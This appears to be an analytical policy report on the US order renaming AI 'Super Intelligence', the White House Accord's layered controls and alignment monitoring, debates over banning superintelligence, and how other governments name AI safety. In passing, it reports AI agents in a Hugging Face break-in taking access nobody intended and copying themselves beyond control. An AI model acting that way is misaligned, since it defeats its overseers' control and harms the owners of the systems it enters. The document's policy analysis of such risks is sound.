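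NASA planned the most technical changes. Space.com obtained an internal schedule and described it in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. The schedule has four phases, runs into December, and covers presentations, exhibits, media interviews, style guides, the titles of parts of the agency, and computer systems that NASA mentions in public material. NASA's planners described at least one update as "a breaking change" that they expected to disrupt existing links between programs. If outside software looks for data under a label or address containing the old term, changing that term can stop the software from finding the data until someone updates its code.

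The Pentagon made the most visible change on 13 November, when it renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Department of War Super Intelligence Office. The office also got a new logo, website and social media account names, according to 72news.ru's *Пентагон переименовал управление ИИ в управление суперинтеллекта* (2026), a Russian report. The office says it will use data and "super intelligence" to improve decisions in daily work and on the battlefield. A reader who knew only Bostrom's definition could easily take this to mean that the American armed forces have a machine that is smarter than humans.

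The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was using the term by 9 November. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, closed a discussion of machine-readable data "in the age of super intelligence", as Newsroom America's *SEC Chairman Atkins Delivers Closing Remarks at Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data* (2026) reported. As an independent agency, the SEC has more distance from the president than a department such as Commerce. Trump's order made no exception for independent regulators, whereas Biden's 2023 order explicitly left them out.

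These agencies changed text, titles, logos and computer labels. Apart from the Navy's line on doctrine, none of the instructions required anyone to buy, test, restrict or stop using an AI system. The changes probably took mainly staff time, and Trump provided no new money for them.

### The White House Accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The order does not mention the Accord, and the two use "Super Intelligence" differently. The order applies the term to everything that counts as AI, including spam filters. The Accord is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and its commitments cover only frontier models.

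Arnold & Porter describes four layers of checks that the signatories committed themselves to:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and in use, and that keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company
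- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all the others

The controls have to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, much like the tasks Lutnick gave CAISI in 2025. But the commitment on hacking deals with models that misbehave without a malicious user, which Trump's June order on AI and security had neglected. The July break-in at Hugging Face probably explains the addition. With working controls, OpenAI's monitors would have been running at the time, and someone would have been responsible for checking that they were.

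The layers resemble the way large American companies check their accounts. Managers keep internal controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm audits the company, and a committee of directors oversees the process. This arrangement is sensible to copy because each group may catch what another missed. But accountants have detailed standards for what correct accounts look like. No comparable standard exists for deciding whether a model is aligned, so two honest auditors could examine the same model and disagree. The companies still have to develop the standards, and a weak standard would make an audit easy to pass.

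The Accord is voluntary. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance promoted it that day as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the Accord's text says that "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" should adopt the four layers, and that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

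Arnold & Porter's lawyers think it could have legal effects sooner. If a company announces that outside auditors check its models and then doesn't hire any, customers or regulators could accuse it of deceptive practices. If it is publicly traded, the SEC could accuse it of misleading investors. A government department or a large customer could write the four layers into its contracts. A court deciding whether another company was negligent could ask why that company hadn't taken precautions its main competitors had accepted.

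Law firms earn money by advising on such risks, so they have a reason to emphasise them. The argument is still plausible for clear promises, such as hiring an outside auditor or setting up a board committee, because anyone can find out whether the company kept them. It is much weaker for the promise to monitor alignment, since a company could monitor badly for years without obviously breaking that promise.

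Trump signed another order that day, setting up America.gov, a site where people can ask about government services in plain language. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and is due to handle transactions such as passport renewals later. The General Services Administration, which manages government property and purchasing, operates the site. The order applies to public services with more than 100,000 users a year, and agencies keep control of their own records. The White House calls the site "SI-powered", but it could have launched the same site as "AI-powered".

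### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced that Jay Clayton would lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). Clayton oversees the American spy agencies as director of national intelligence, and he chaired the SEC during Trump's first term.

Clayton's two jobs suit two parts of the administration's policy. In June Trump let the head of the National Security Agency decide which frontier models need special attention, so putting another intelligence official in charge continued a pattern. His years at the SEC also gave him experience of the auditors and board committees the Accord relies on. He has less obvious experience with the technical work of judging whether a model is safe, and would need other people for that. CNA reported on 12 October that officials from NIST's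 testing center were to move to the White House.

The task force could matter more to AI companies than the renaming does. Writing "SI" on its website gives an agency no new power, but an official with the president's support can call in executives, ask for information and recommend orders. Clayton's appointment did not give him legal power over the companies, however. His influence, like the Accord, depends largely on their cooperation, unless he uses an agency's existing powers or Congress gives him new ones.

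### The claim about the Securities and Exchange Commission

By mid-November Trump had promised an official ban on the term "artificial intelligence" without explaining how it would work or what would happen to people who broke it, according to 72news.ru. On 28 November, the day the draft definition was due, he named SEC chairman Atkins to carry it out. Angry that Fox News host Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial" on her programme, he posted that Atkins "will soon be making that term mandatory", meaning "Super Intelligence", and that Atkins, like him, "likes ACCURACY in language!"

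The SEC is an odd choice for this. It regulates stock and bond markets and has little or no power over broadcasters, as Inquisitr's *Trump says SEC's Paul Atkins will make 'Super Intelligence' mandatory* (2026) noted. It could tell Fox Corporation, a publicly traded company, what to write in its annual report, but not tell Bream what to say on television.

For listed companies, the SEC has several options of different strength, which The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) sets out:

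- Its staff could issue guidance recommending the term. Guidance does not bind companies, though many follow it to avoid trouble.
- Staff could look for "AI" in the reports that companies file and send questions to those that use it. Answering takes lawyers' time, so some companies might change the word just to stop the letters.
- The SEC could use its legal authority to define terms, and tell companies that a similar term would mislead investors.
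- It could write a binding rule. This would normally mean proposing the rule, taking comments from the public and analysing whether the benefits justify the costs to companies.

A binding rule would be hard to defend. Thousands of companies would have to revise their reports, websites and risk warnings, at a cost that is fairly easy to estimate. It is harder to see how investors would benefit, because they already know roughly what "artificial intelligence" means, and two names for the same technology would make companies harder to compare.

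The argument from accuracy could also work against the SEC. If a small company that sells spam filters had to tell investors it was a "super intelligence" business, some of them might think it had built something far more advanced and pay too much for its shares. The SEC exists partly to stop companies from misleading investors in this way. It could require a footnote explaining that "super intelligence" means AI, but investors would then still need the old term to understand the new one.

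Companies could also sue under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people say things. The SEC can require companies to disclose facts, such as their debts. A rule on "super intelligence" would make companies use the president's preferred name, which many experts dispute, for something their reports already describe, without adding any facts. The SEC would probably have more trouble justifying this than an ordinary disclosure rule, although a court might be more lenient if the rule applied only to official filings, not advertising or interviews.

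The White House and the SEC did not immediately explain what they planned, and no proposed rule seems to have followed by the end of November. Some people outside government have adopted the term even without a rule. At a White House event, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, said "AI" and then corrected himself to "SI".

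## Arguments for and against the official use of "superintelligence"

President Trump wants people to call all AI "Super Intelligence", including spam filters. Campaigners and some lawmakers want to reserve "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than any person, and to put special rules on building it. These proposals conflict, because if the word covers every AI system, it can't also single out the most dangerous one.

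### Whether "artificial" means fake

The White House supports the new name by arguing that "artificial" suggests something fake, that the name should keep up with what the technology can do, and that a better name would show the technology's promise.

Trump told reporters, "We're using the word super because the other word is a fake word," according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, explained the objection better when he told Fox News that "artificial" makes him think of sweeteners and flavourings, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026).

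Similar complaints about the name "artificial intelligence" are nearly as old as the field. In Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026), a professor of computer science recalls that Arthur Samuel, an early AI researcher, worried that the name made the research sound phony. "Artificial" can mean fake, as in an artificial smile, or human-made, as in artificial light. John McCarthy introduced the name in a 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College, partly to distinguish his subject from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He later thought "machine intelligence" would have been better.

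Other respected people have shared Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", but that is not an argument for "super". "Machine intelligence" also avoids any hint of fakery, without implying how intelligent the machine is. British researchers used the term for years, and the University of Edinburgh set up a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in 1966. The alternatives in Trump's social media poll included three terms that praise the technology: "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence (Origo, *Trump menetelése folytatódik*, 2026, a Hungarian report).

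Americans also probably don't think AI is fake. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Hindustan Times cited, 71 per cent of people preferred stricter guardrails on AI, which they would be unlikely to want if they thought it was fake.

### Keeping the name up to date

White House officials wrote in a fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk that the new name "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today". They think the term "artificial intelligence" implies only imitating or automating what humans do.

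They are right that the technology has changed enormously, but a field's name rarely describes how far the field has progressed. Allen Newell, another pioneer of AI, at first preferred "complex information processing". He came round to "artificial intelligence", and according to Nautilus he expected it to "grow to become exactly what its field comes to mean". That is roughly what happened, as people now use the term for programs that write software and hold conversations, with little confusion. A name that has to match capability would also need replacing whenever capability grew, so officials who call today's models "super" would need a stronger term for the models of 2030.

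The other difficulty is that the word already had another meaning. Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell University, told the news agency AFP that "super intelligence" implies surpassing human intelligence, according to HotNews.ro's *De ce vrea de fapt Trump să se spună „super inteligență*. Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, said it "exaggerates the current capacities of AI", according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*. Ben Leong, who teaches computing at the National University of Singapore, thinks experts will probably want to keep the term for something more advanced than today's AI.

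Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, told *Nature* that superintelligence is an aspiration and not yet a reality. According to *Nautilus*, he compared Trump's change to renaming biology "eternal life technologies". Russell signed the 2025 statement against building superintelligence, so he has his own reasons to protect the strict meaning. His comparison is still a good one, because although biologists may one day extend life a great deal, "eternal life technologies" would not describe what biology students learn today.

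A defender of the order could answer that it openly defines Super Intelligence as ordinary AI, so a careful reader will know what the name means. *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American medical research agency, reprints the federal definition of AI with "[Super]" in place of "Artificial". The conditions a system has to meet are unchanged, so anyone who reads the notice can see that the new name doesn't imply any new capability.

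But most people will see the name without the definition. On 7 October the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality launched its "Super Intelligence for Healthcare Improvement Initiative", according to the American Hospital Association. A patient who hears that a clinic uses super intelligence might reasonably think the software knows better than the doctor. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* raises the same worry about chatbots, that people might check answers less carefully or let a system act for them when they shouldn't. This effect is plausible but has not been measured.

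### Showing the promise

White House spokesperson Liz Huston said the government should use a name that reflects "the full promise and opportunities of this technology", according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Her argument doesn't depend on what AI can do today. Governments often give their programmes hopeful names, and officials who want hospitals and small firms to try AI may see no harm in giving the technology a more attractive name.

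"Superintelligence" may not be more attractive, though. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a professor of marketing at the University of Chicago, told AFP that if "artificial" scares people, "super" sounds even more worrying. He called the term the wrong choice and doubted that any new name would change public opinion. He cited no experiment, but the question is within his expertise.

TechRadar's *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* is more encouraging for the White House. American interest in "super intelligence" on Google roughly tripled at one point after the order, while the rest of the world took little notice. But the searches are better evidence of curiosity than of acceptance, because people look up phrases that are in the news, and Trump had called anyone who avoided this one the enemy.

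Using "superintelligence" to promote AI also makes it harder to distinguish existing AI from the kind some people fear. In early November Trump posted that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)" and would help states that wanted to become "RICH by having them" (probably meaning data centers). He was supporting an industry as his order defines the term, but Bostrom's definition would mean he was supporting machines that outdo the best human experts at nearly everything. An official who likes AI but doesn't want anyone to build superintelligence now has trouble saying so in the government's vocabulary.

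American diplomats have the same problem. *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (Lee, 2026) reports that on 22 September Michael Drager, a State Department official, told staff who work with the United Nations and similar bodies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout their "documents and positions". If another country proposes a treaty on superintelligence, the diplomats will need a different name for what it covers.

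### Searching for scientific papers

PubMed, the American government's database of biomedical research, has told users about NIH's switch to the new terms, and scientists have criticised the move, according to a *BMJ* report cited by Newsbeast, a Greek news site. In Pharyngula's *He's polluting everything* (2026), a biologist wrote that he had found the announcement on every article he looked at. He thought the president was meddling in things he did not understand.

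A notice is irritating, but it does not stop anyone from finding a paper. The more serious worry is what might follow. Doctors often rely on systematic reviews, in which researchers try to collect every study on a question and combine the results. The researchers search databases for a fixed list of terms, and missing some studies can change the conclusion. PubMed helps by attaching standard subject headings to papers, so a search for one heading also finds papers that use different words.

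If officials replaced the heading "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", a reviewer using an old list of terms could miss new papers. Librarians could prevent most of these omissions by linking the old heading to the new one, as they do when medical terms change. They would have more trouble separating the few papers about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense from the thousands under the same heading about software that reads X-rays. Most authors don't work for the American government and would go on writing "artificial intelligence" in their titles, so the heading would use a term that most of the papers under it did not.

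### Compelled speech and the news media

Some critics object mainly to forcing people to use the word. FIRE, an American free-speech group, accepts in *Can Trump force Americans to call AI ‘super intelligence’?* that the government can tell its employees what to write in official communications. But the government can't stop those employees from saying "artificial intelligence" when they speak for themselves, and no official can require companies, journalists or the public to use the new term. FIRE objects particularly to making companies repeat the president's value judgement about a technology. This objection is stronger than it would be against a neutral term such as "machine intelligence", because "super" is plainly a value judgement.

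Trump has blurred these limits. On 27 October he asked when *The Wall Street Journal* would start using "SI", and promised to ban the old term "in all relevant documents, and everything else". A month later he said the Securities and Exchange Commission would require the new term. Billy Binion, a reporter for *Reason* magazine, pointed out that people had criticised progressives for policing language in much the same way, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*.

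So far this objection is mostly about threats. FIRE agrees that Trump is free to criticise journalists and to try to make his term popular, and he has not announced a penalty. A threat can still work without one, because a company that wants a federal contract may decide that writing "SI" is an easy way to avoid annoying anyone. No court would review that decision.

News organisations have mostly kept their own style. Newsbeast reported in October that large American outlets were still writing "AI" and, citing Forbes, that the Associated Press (AP) Stylebook, which many newsrooms follow, still used "artificial intelligence". AP had already been trying to keep exaggeration out of reporting on AI. Landymore (2026), in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown Because the Associated Press Stylebook Clarifies*, described a reminder, given at least two days before Trump signed his order, that journalists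 should not write about AI systems as if they were people. Using "super intelligence" for software such as spam filters would be hard to reconcile with that advice.

Editors also have practical reasons not to adopt the new name. Their readers have to recognise the subject, and many live in countries where the name hasn't changed. Reporters can also tell readers what the government calls AI without using the name as their own. AP's Lee put "super intelligence" in quotation marks and wrote that Trump was attempting to rebrand the technology.

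Companies are divided over the term. Elon Musk announced that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI. On third-quarter earnings calls, he and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said "super intelligence", while the chief executives of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet stayed with "AI", according to Tom's Guide. Sam Altman said OpenAI had no plans to change its name, and its president, Greg Brockman, said "artificial intelligence" at the White House with Trump present. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, is also keeping the old term. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state to keep it the day after Trump's order. TechRadar noted that the federal government's main AI website kept the address ai.gov.

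### A ban that would cover spam filters

The two proposals conflict most clearly in a law that bans superintelligence. Suppose Congress passed a one-sentence law saying "No person may develop super intelligence," and a prosecutor took the meaning of "super intelligence" from Trump's order.

The order's ban on developing "super intelligence" is meant to stop a machine that could overpower humanity, but its definition would also ban a large part of ordinary software. An office manager who trained a spam filter on last year's messages would break the law, and so would a bank that trained a program to spot stolen cards.

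The bills in Congress avoid this because their sponsors wrote their own definitions. When Congress defines a word in a statute, courts apply that definition, whatever the word means elsewhere. A system meets the definition in Sanders and Casar's bill only if it exceeds human performance in most domains or is able to destroy or disempower humanity, so a spam filter would not qualify. Trump's order would not override these definitions, because he wrote that his own applies for the purposes of the order and "except where otherwise provided by law".

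Even the one-sentence ban would probably not send the office manager to prison, because judges usually interpret an undefined word by its ordinary meaning and the law's purpose. Merriam-Webster, a dictionary publisher, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human intelligence, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why is the State Department replacing artificial intelligence with super intelligence?*. The example illustrates the risk of careless drafting, which would be greater if Congress adopted a broad federal definition of Super Intelligence and a later ban referred to it.

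A definition in a bill helps less in public debate, because few voters will read it. An opponent could say that Sanders wants to ban "SI", the technology that helps people renew their passports, and the government's official vocabulary would make this sound accurate. Journalists can get the definition wrong too. Attack of the Fanboy described the bill as a ban on superintelligence "that cannot be controlled by humans", but the sponsors' definition has no such condition, so the bill would also ban a superintelligence that humans could control.

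### A name for a future danger

Campaigners for a law on superintelligence argue that a danger needs a name before anyone can legislate on it. In September, 63 per cent of Americans polled by Politico thought that AI carried at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But Congress can't tell from this worry whether to restrict chatbots, data centers or military drones. A law specifically on superintelligence would let people keep the AI they use now, while making companies stop trying to build something that might overpower humanity.

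Campaigners also think a ban has to come early, since a system that could resist its operators might resist regulators as well. Such a ban would have a precedent, as many countries banned human cloning before anyone had cloned a person.

Cloning, however, is much easier to define than superintelligence. A geneticist can compare two people's DNA to tell whether one is a clone of the other, but no comparable test exists for superintelligence. If a developer can't tell whether a ban covers its next model, it may stop work that nobody wanted to ban, or carry on and argue about the definition in court.

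The vagueness of "superintelligence" is a decisive objection to a ban that relies on the word alone. The objection is weaker against a law that uses the word to state its purpose but uses something measurable, such as computing power, to decide who has duties now. Both American bills do this for their immediate requirements.

Other critics say the word flatters the companies. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said developers have "every interest in calling it super, hyper, superior and whatnot intelligence", and dismissed this as "just marketing", according to The Week. He was talking about Trump's change of name, but the point also applies to a company that names a laboratory after superintelligence. Investors may pay more for shares in a company if they expect it to build a machine smarter than humans rather than a good office assistant. A senator who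 proposes to ban superintelligence also lends some support to the idea that the company might build it.

I would be wrong to conclude from this that the danger is invented.

 

Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its stock market flotation. Companies write that section to warn investors, and partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so it is an unlikely place for advertising. Even if a company profits from frightening language, its fear may be justified.

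The last objection is that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms, such as biased hiring software or chatbots that give bad medical advice. Researchers have tested this claim in experiments, but the objection is also about what governments should do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make that argument most fully in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades as people learned to use them. They think governments should worry more about a system's power to affect the world than about its intelligence. If AI is a normal technology, they argue, drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm, for instance by leaving AI in the hands of a few companies. They would prefer to make society more resilient to many kinds of failure.

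The break-in at Hugging Face is awkward for both sides of this argument. A ban on superintelligence would not have covered the agents, and better isolation and monitoring, which Narayanan and Kapoor would favour, might have stopped them. But the agents also took access that nobody had meant to give them, which makes it harder to argue that owners simply decide how much power a system has. Legislators could address both points with rules for AI that breaks into other computers or copies itself without permission. Officials can already test for those abilities, and the law would not need to mention "superintelligence".

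## The terms other governments and international bodies use

No other government seems to have adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI. The move away from "safety" is more widespread but uneven. The international summits and the network of national institutes have dropped the word from their titles, but at least six institutes have kept it. Countries can't be sorted neatly by which word they use, because several languages don't separate safety from security the way English does.

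### One Chinese word for two English ones

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Britain's 2025 renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute is almost invisible in Chinese. Both names would normally translate as the AI *anquan* institute. *Not All anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) opens with this example.

Zhao, of Wuhan University, wants Chinese engineers and computer scientists to use *anquan* only for safety and *anbao* for security. *Anbao* already refers to guarding people and property, for example in the name of a liaison scheme between the Chinese embassy in Peru, the Peruvian police and Chinese companies there. Zhao rejected another candidate, *anfang*, because it makes people think of cameras and burglar alarms. Laws and standards would keep their titles, so an author citing China's Cybersecurity Law, which has *anquan* in its name, would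 write the official title and add the *anbao* version in brackets once.

Zhao's best example is a self-driving car. Its maker argues that the car has a safeguard for every hazard the engineers identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on software updates and installs an update that changes a setting in the car's perception system. This security attack invalidates the maker's safety argument. But if the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may only check whether the list of hazards is complete, and never ask who might attack the car or how the maker verifies its updates.

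That mistake is plausible, though Zhao gives no example of reviewers making it. Zhao accepts that established usage is the strongest objection to the proposal, and expects *anbao* to die out if it doesn't help people. Even if the term catches on, it will probably spread through papers and textbooks first, so official Chinese documents are likely to stay ambiguous for years.

Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a document with the English title *AI Safety Governance Framework*, although the committee's own English name includes "Cybersecurity". Counting the two words in translated Chinese documents would therefore mostly measure translators' habits, and the words alone can't show that China stayed with safety while Britain moved to security. The harms that the documents cover are easier to compare.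 The Chinese framework covers biased models, attacks on models and the use of models in cyberattacks, which is close to the range of "AI safety" in Britain's founding paper of 2023.

French also blurs the distinction, because *sécurité* can mean either "safety" or "security". In November 2026 the Élysée, the French president's office, published the same text in French and English. The French title, Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), uses only *sécurité*, while the English title, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), uses both English words. A translation of President Emmanuel Macron's post about it, in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), renders *sécurité* as "security" in one place and "safety" in another. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), which reads like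 a machine translation, calls Japan's AI Safety Institute the "Japanese Institute of Security of AI". French has a second noun, *sûreté*, but nuclear engineers use it for preventing accidents and airports use it for preventing attacks.

Korean distinguishes safety (*anjeon*) from security (*boan*) as clearly as English does. *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* (박, 2026) uses both words in its headline because OpenAI, which had been working with South Korea on security, was now adding safety. Japan's AI safety institute writes the English word "safety" in Japanese script, as does *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026).

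### A dialogue with two names

American and Chinese officials were already discussing AI before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described these talks in plain terms, and the argument over a name began only with the visit.

According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Trump posted on 25 September, the last day of the visit, that Xi "seemed to like" calling the technology "SUPER INTELLIGENCE". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) goes further, saying that the two presidents agreed to call AI super intelligence.

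Beijing never confirmed that. Its own statement of 26 September used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". When reporters asked about the American wording, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added that the parties could talk more "to seek consensus", which suggests they had not reached one.

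Chinese officials have also kept using the term "artificial intelligence". At the time of the visit, the Greek news site Reporter.gr noted that Xi had not commented publicly on the new name and that his interpreters were still using the Chinese term for artificial intelligence. Two days after the ministry's answer, spokesman Guo Jiakun referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump's complaint about "artificial" may also mean little to Chinese speakers, because the Chinese equivalent, *rengong*, means made by human work and doesn't suggest a fake.

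The two names haven't hindered the talks so far. Both governments described the same plan to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. In November he added the testing of advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). By then he was calling the talks a "dialogue with China on SI".

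The wording could matter more for the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua reported that Xi wanted to prevent "security risks associated with AI" and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that neither government put the understanding in a written statement, so outsiders have only each side's description of it.

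If "SI" has the meaning in Trump's order, the understanding covers any program that picks targets, however simple. Nick Bostrom's older sense of the term would limit it to a machine that doesn't exist yet. Chinese officials are unlikely to misread it that way, because they talk about AI and know what the Americans mean by SI, but a general or a journalist reading about the understanding in five years might. "Major" is at least as vague, and the two sides don't seem to have defined that either.

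An article by VOA, which the American government funds, shows how awkward the new term is. It explains SI as "commonly known as artificial intelligence or AI" and then uses both abbreviations. It also quotes an essay by Alexandr Wang of Meta about a machine a thousand times smarter than people, and a congresswoman who wants to ban artificial superintelligence. The article does not explain that neither of them is talking about the SI in its headline.

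### Replies from Seoul and Moscow

South Korea, an American ally, turned down the new name within about a week of Trump's order. A science ministry official said there had been "no consideration at our level of using such terminology", according to The Korea Times' *Korea has no plans to follow US push to replace term AI* (2026). The ministry was clarifying a remark by its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, who had said "SI" in parliament while describing American plans.

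Bae was more impressed by the ambition behind the name. He cited the American push as one reason for a new state-backed project to build a leading Korean model. A Korean task force on AI-powered cyberattacks has also promised a strategy for "the age of superintelligence" (the English wording is from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches task force against AI-powered cyberattacks*). The phrase seems to be a loose way of saying that AI is about to become very powerful, and the task force otherwise uses the term "AI".

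The Russian government objected outright. On 12 October, deputy foreign minister Alexander Alimov told Sputnik that American attempts to replace "generally accepted and clear terminology" were concerning (*Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). He thought the new name departed from the principles that people should control important decisions and that AI should benefit humanity. He also saw it as part of an American strategy of technological dominance, which he blamed for concentrating technology in a few countries and companies, for unilateral sanctions and for a wider digital divide.

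Alimov is right that the old term is widely accepted, and many Western critics of the order have said the same. His first reason is much weaker, because a name doesn't take decisions away from anybody, and five weeks later the Americans were saying that humans must stay involved in military decisions. His second reason is a complaint about American policy, prompted by the name. Trump does talk about winning an AI race, but he was already doing so when he still called the technology AI. Russia is also under American sanctions, so Alimov had reasons to object that have little to do with the name.

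### "Systemic risk" in European law

The European Union has its own term, "systemic risk", which, unlike "safety" in the texts of 2023, has a legal definition with duties attached. The AI Act defines it as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the European market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

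The phrase comes from finance, where one bank's failure can bring down others. The comparison works fairly well for AI, because if a thousand companies build products on one model with a dangerous flaw, all thousand products may have it.

The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, which is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The developer must then test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

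Details are in a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 and companies can use to show that they comply. The code has a chapter on "Safety and Security", and companies have to consider four risks in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

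They also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The chapter distinguishes the "safety" and "security" in its title roughly as engineers do. Its safety measures deal with a model's effects on the world, while its security measures mainly stop people from stealing the model.

The first three risks are close to the list the British and American institutes were left with in 2025, though Europe is clearer about loss of control. Manipulation is the exception, since the British government stopped naming it when it renamed its institute. Europe also regulates biased hiring software, but under a separate label in the same law ("high-risk" systems), so neither "safety" nor "systemic risk" has to cover everything.

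### National institutes and their network

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia all had an "AI Safety Institute" in 2026. The Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 people, on 8 and 9 October, a week after Trump told American agencies to stop writing "AI". UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) uses the name for the Singaporean and Canadian institutes. India announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025 and doesn't seem to have renamed it.

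The French government founded its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security on 31 January 2025, two weeks before the British renaming, so it was not following Britain's choice of "security". The French name again uses *sécurité*, which could just as well have been translated as "safety".

The network these institutes belong to did drop "safety" from its name. The British government's release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced on 9 December 2025 that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members had confirmed the change at a meeting in San Diego, and Britain became the coordinator. The stated reason was that the network's priorities had evolved and its science had to keep pace with the technology, but the release does not explain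 why "safety" was no longer suitable.

The new name describes the members' joint work but not its purpose, which suits a mixed group. Five of the ten founding members still had a safety institute, but the American and British bodies had already dropped "safety" from their names. NIST, which houses the American center, describes the center's role in the network partly as reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. A Canadian safety official might not describe the work that way, but could still agree with NIST that tests should be accurate.

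The network's work fits its new title, though it would also have been normal for a network of safety institutes. Members met in Seoul in the summer of 2026 and completed their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which helps outside evaluators choose tests, compare results and draw out what a model can really do. In separate papers, the Singaporean institute discussed how to test whole systems and not just models, and the Canadian institute argued for openness about test methods, except where details could help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard.

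An institute's name is also a poor guide to its capacity. South Korea kept "safety" in its institute's name but had only six people doing technical evaluations in September 2026, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to the Korean newspaper 이데일리 (*AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’*, 2026). The three countries may count staff differently, but that can't explain much of such a large gap.

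### From Safety to Action to Impact

The summits' titles changed more than any government's terms did. The table compares the risks mentioned in each summit's main text. For Seoul, it uses the ministers' statement because it is more specific than the leaders' declaration.

| Summit | Main risks in the text | Britain and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation, bias, privacy | Both signed |
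| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Help with chemical and biological weapons, models that evade human oversight | Both signed |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Unequal access, concentrated markets, disrupted jobs, energy use, damage to reliable information | Neither signed |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Unequal access, lack of skills, energy use, security of AI systems | Both signed |

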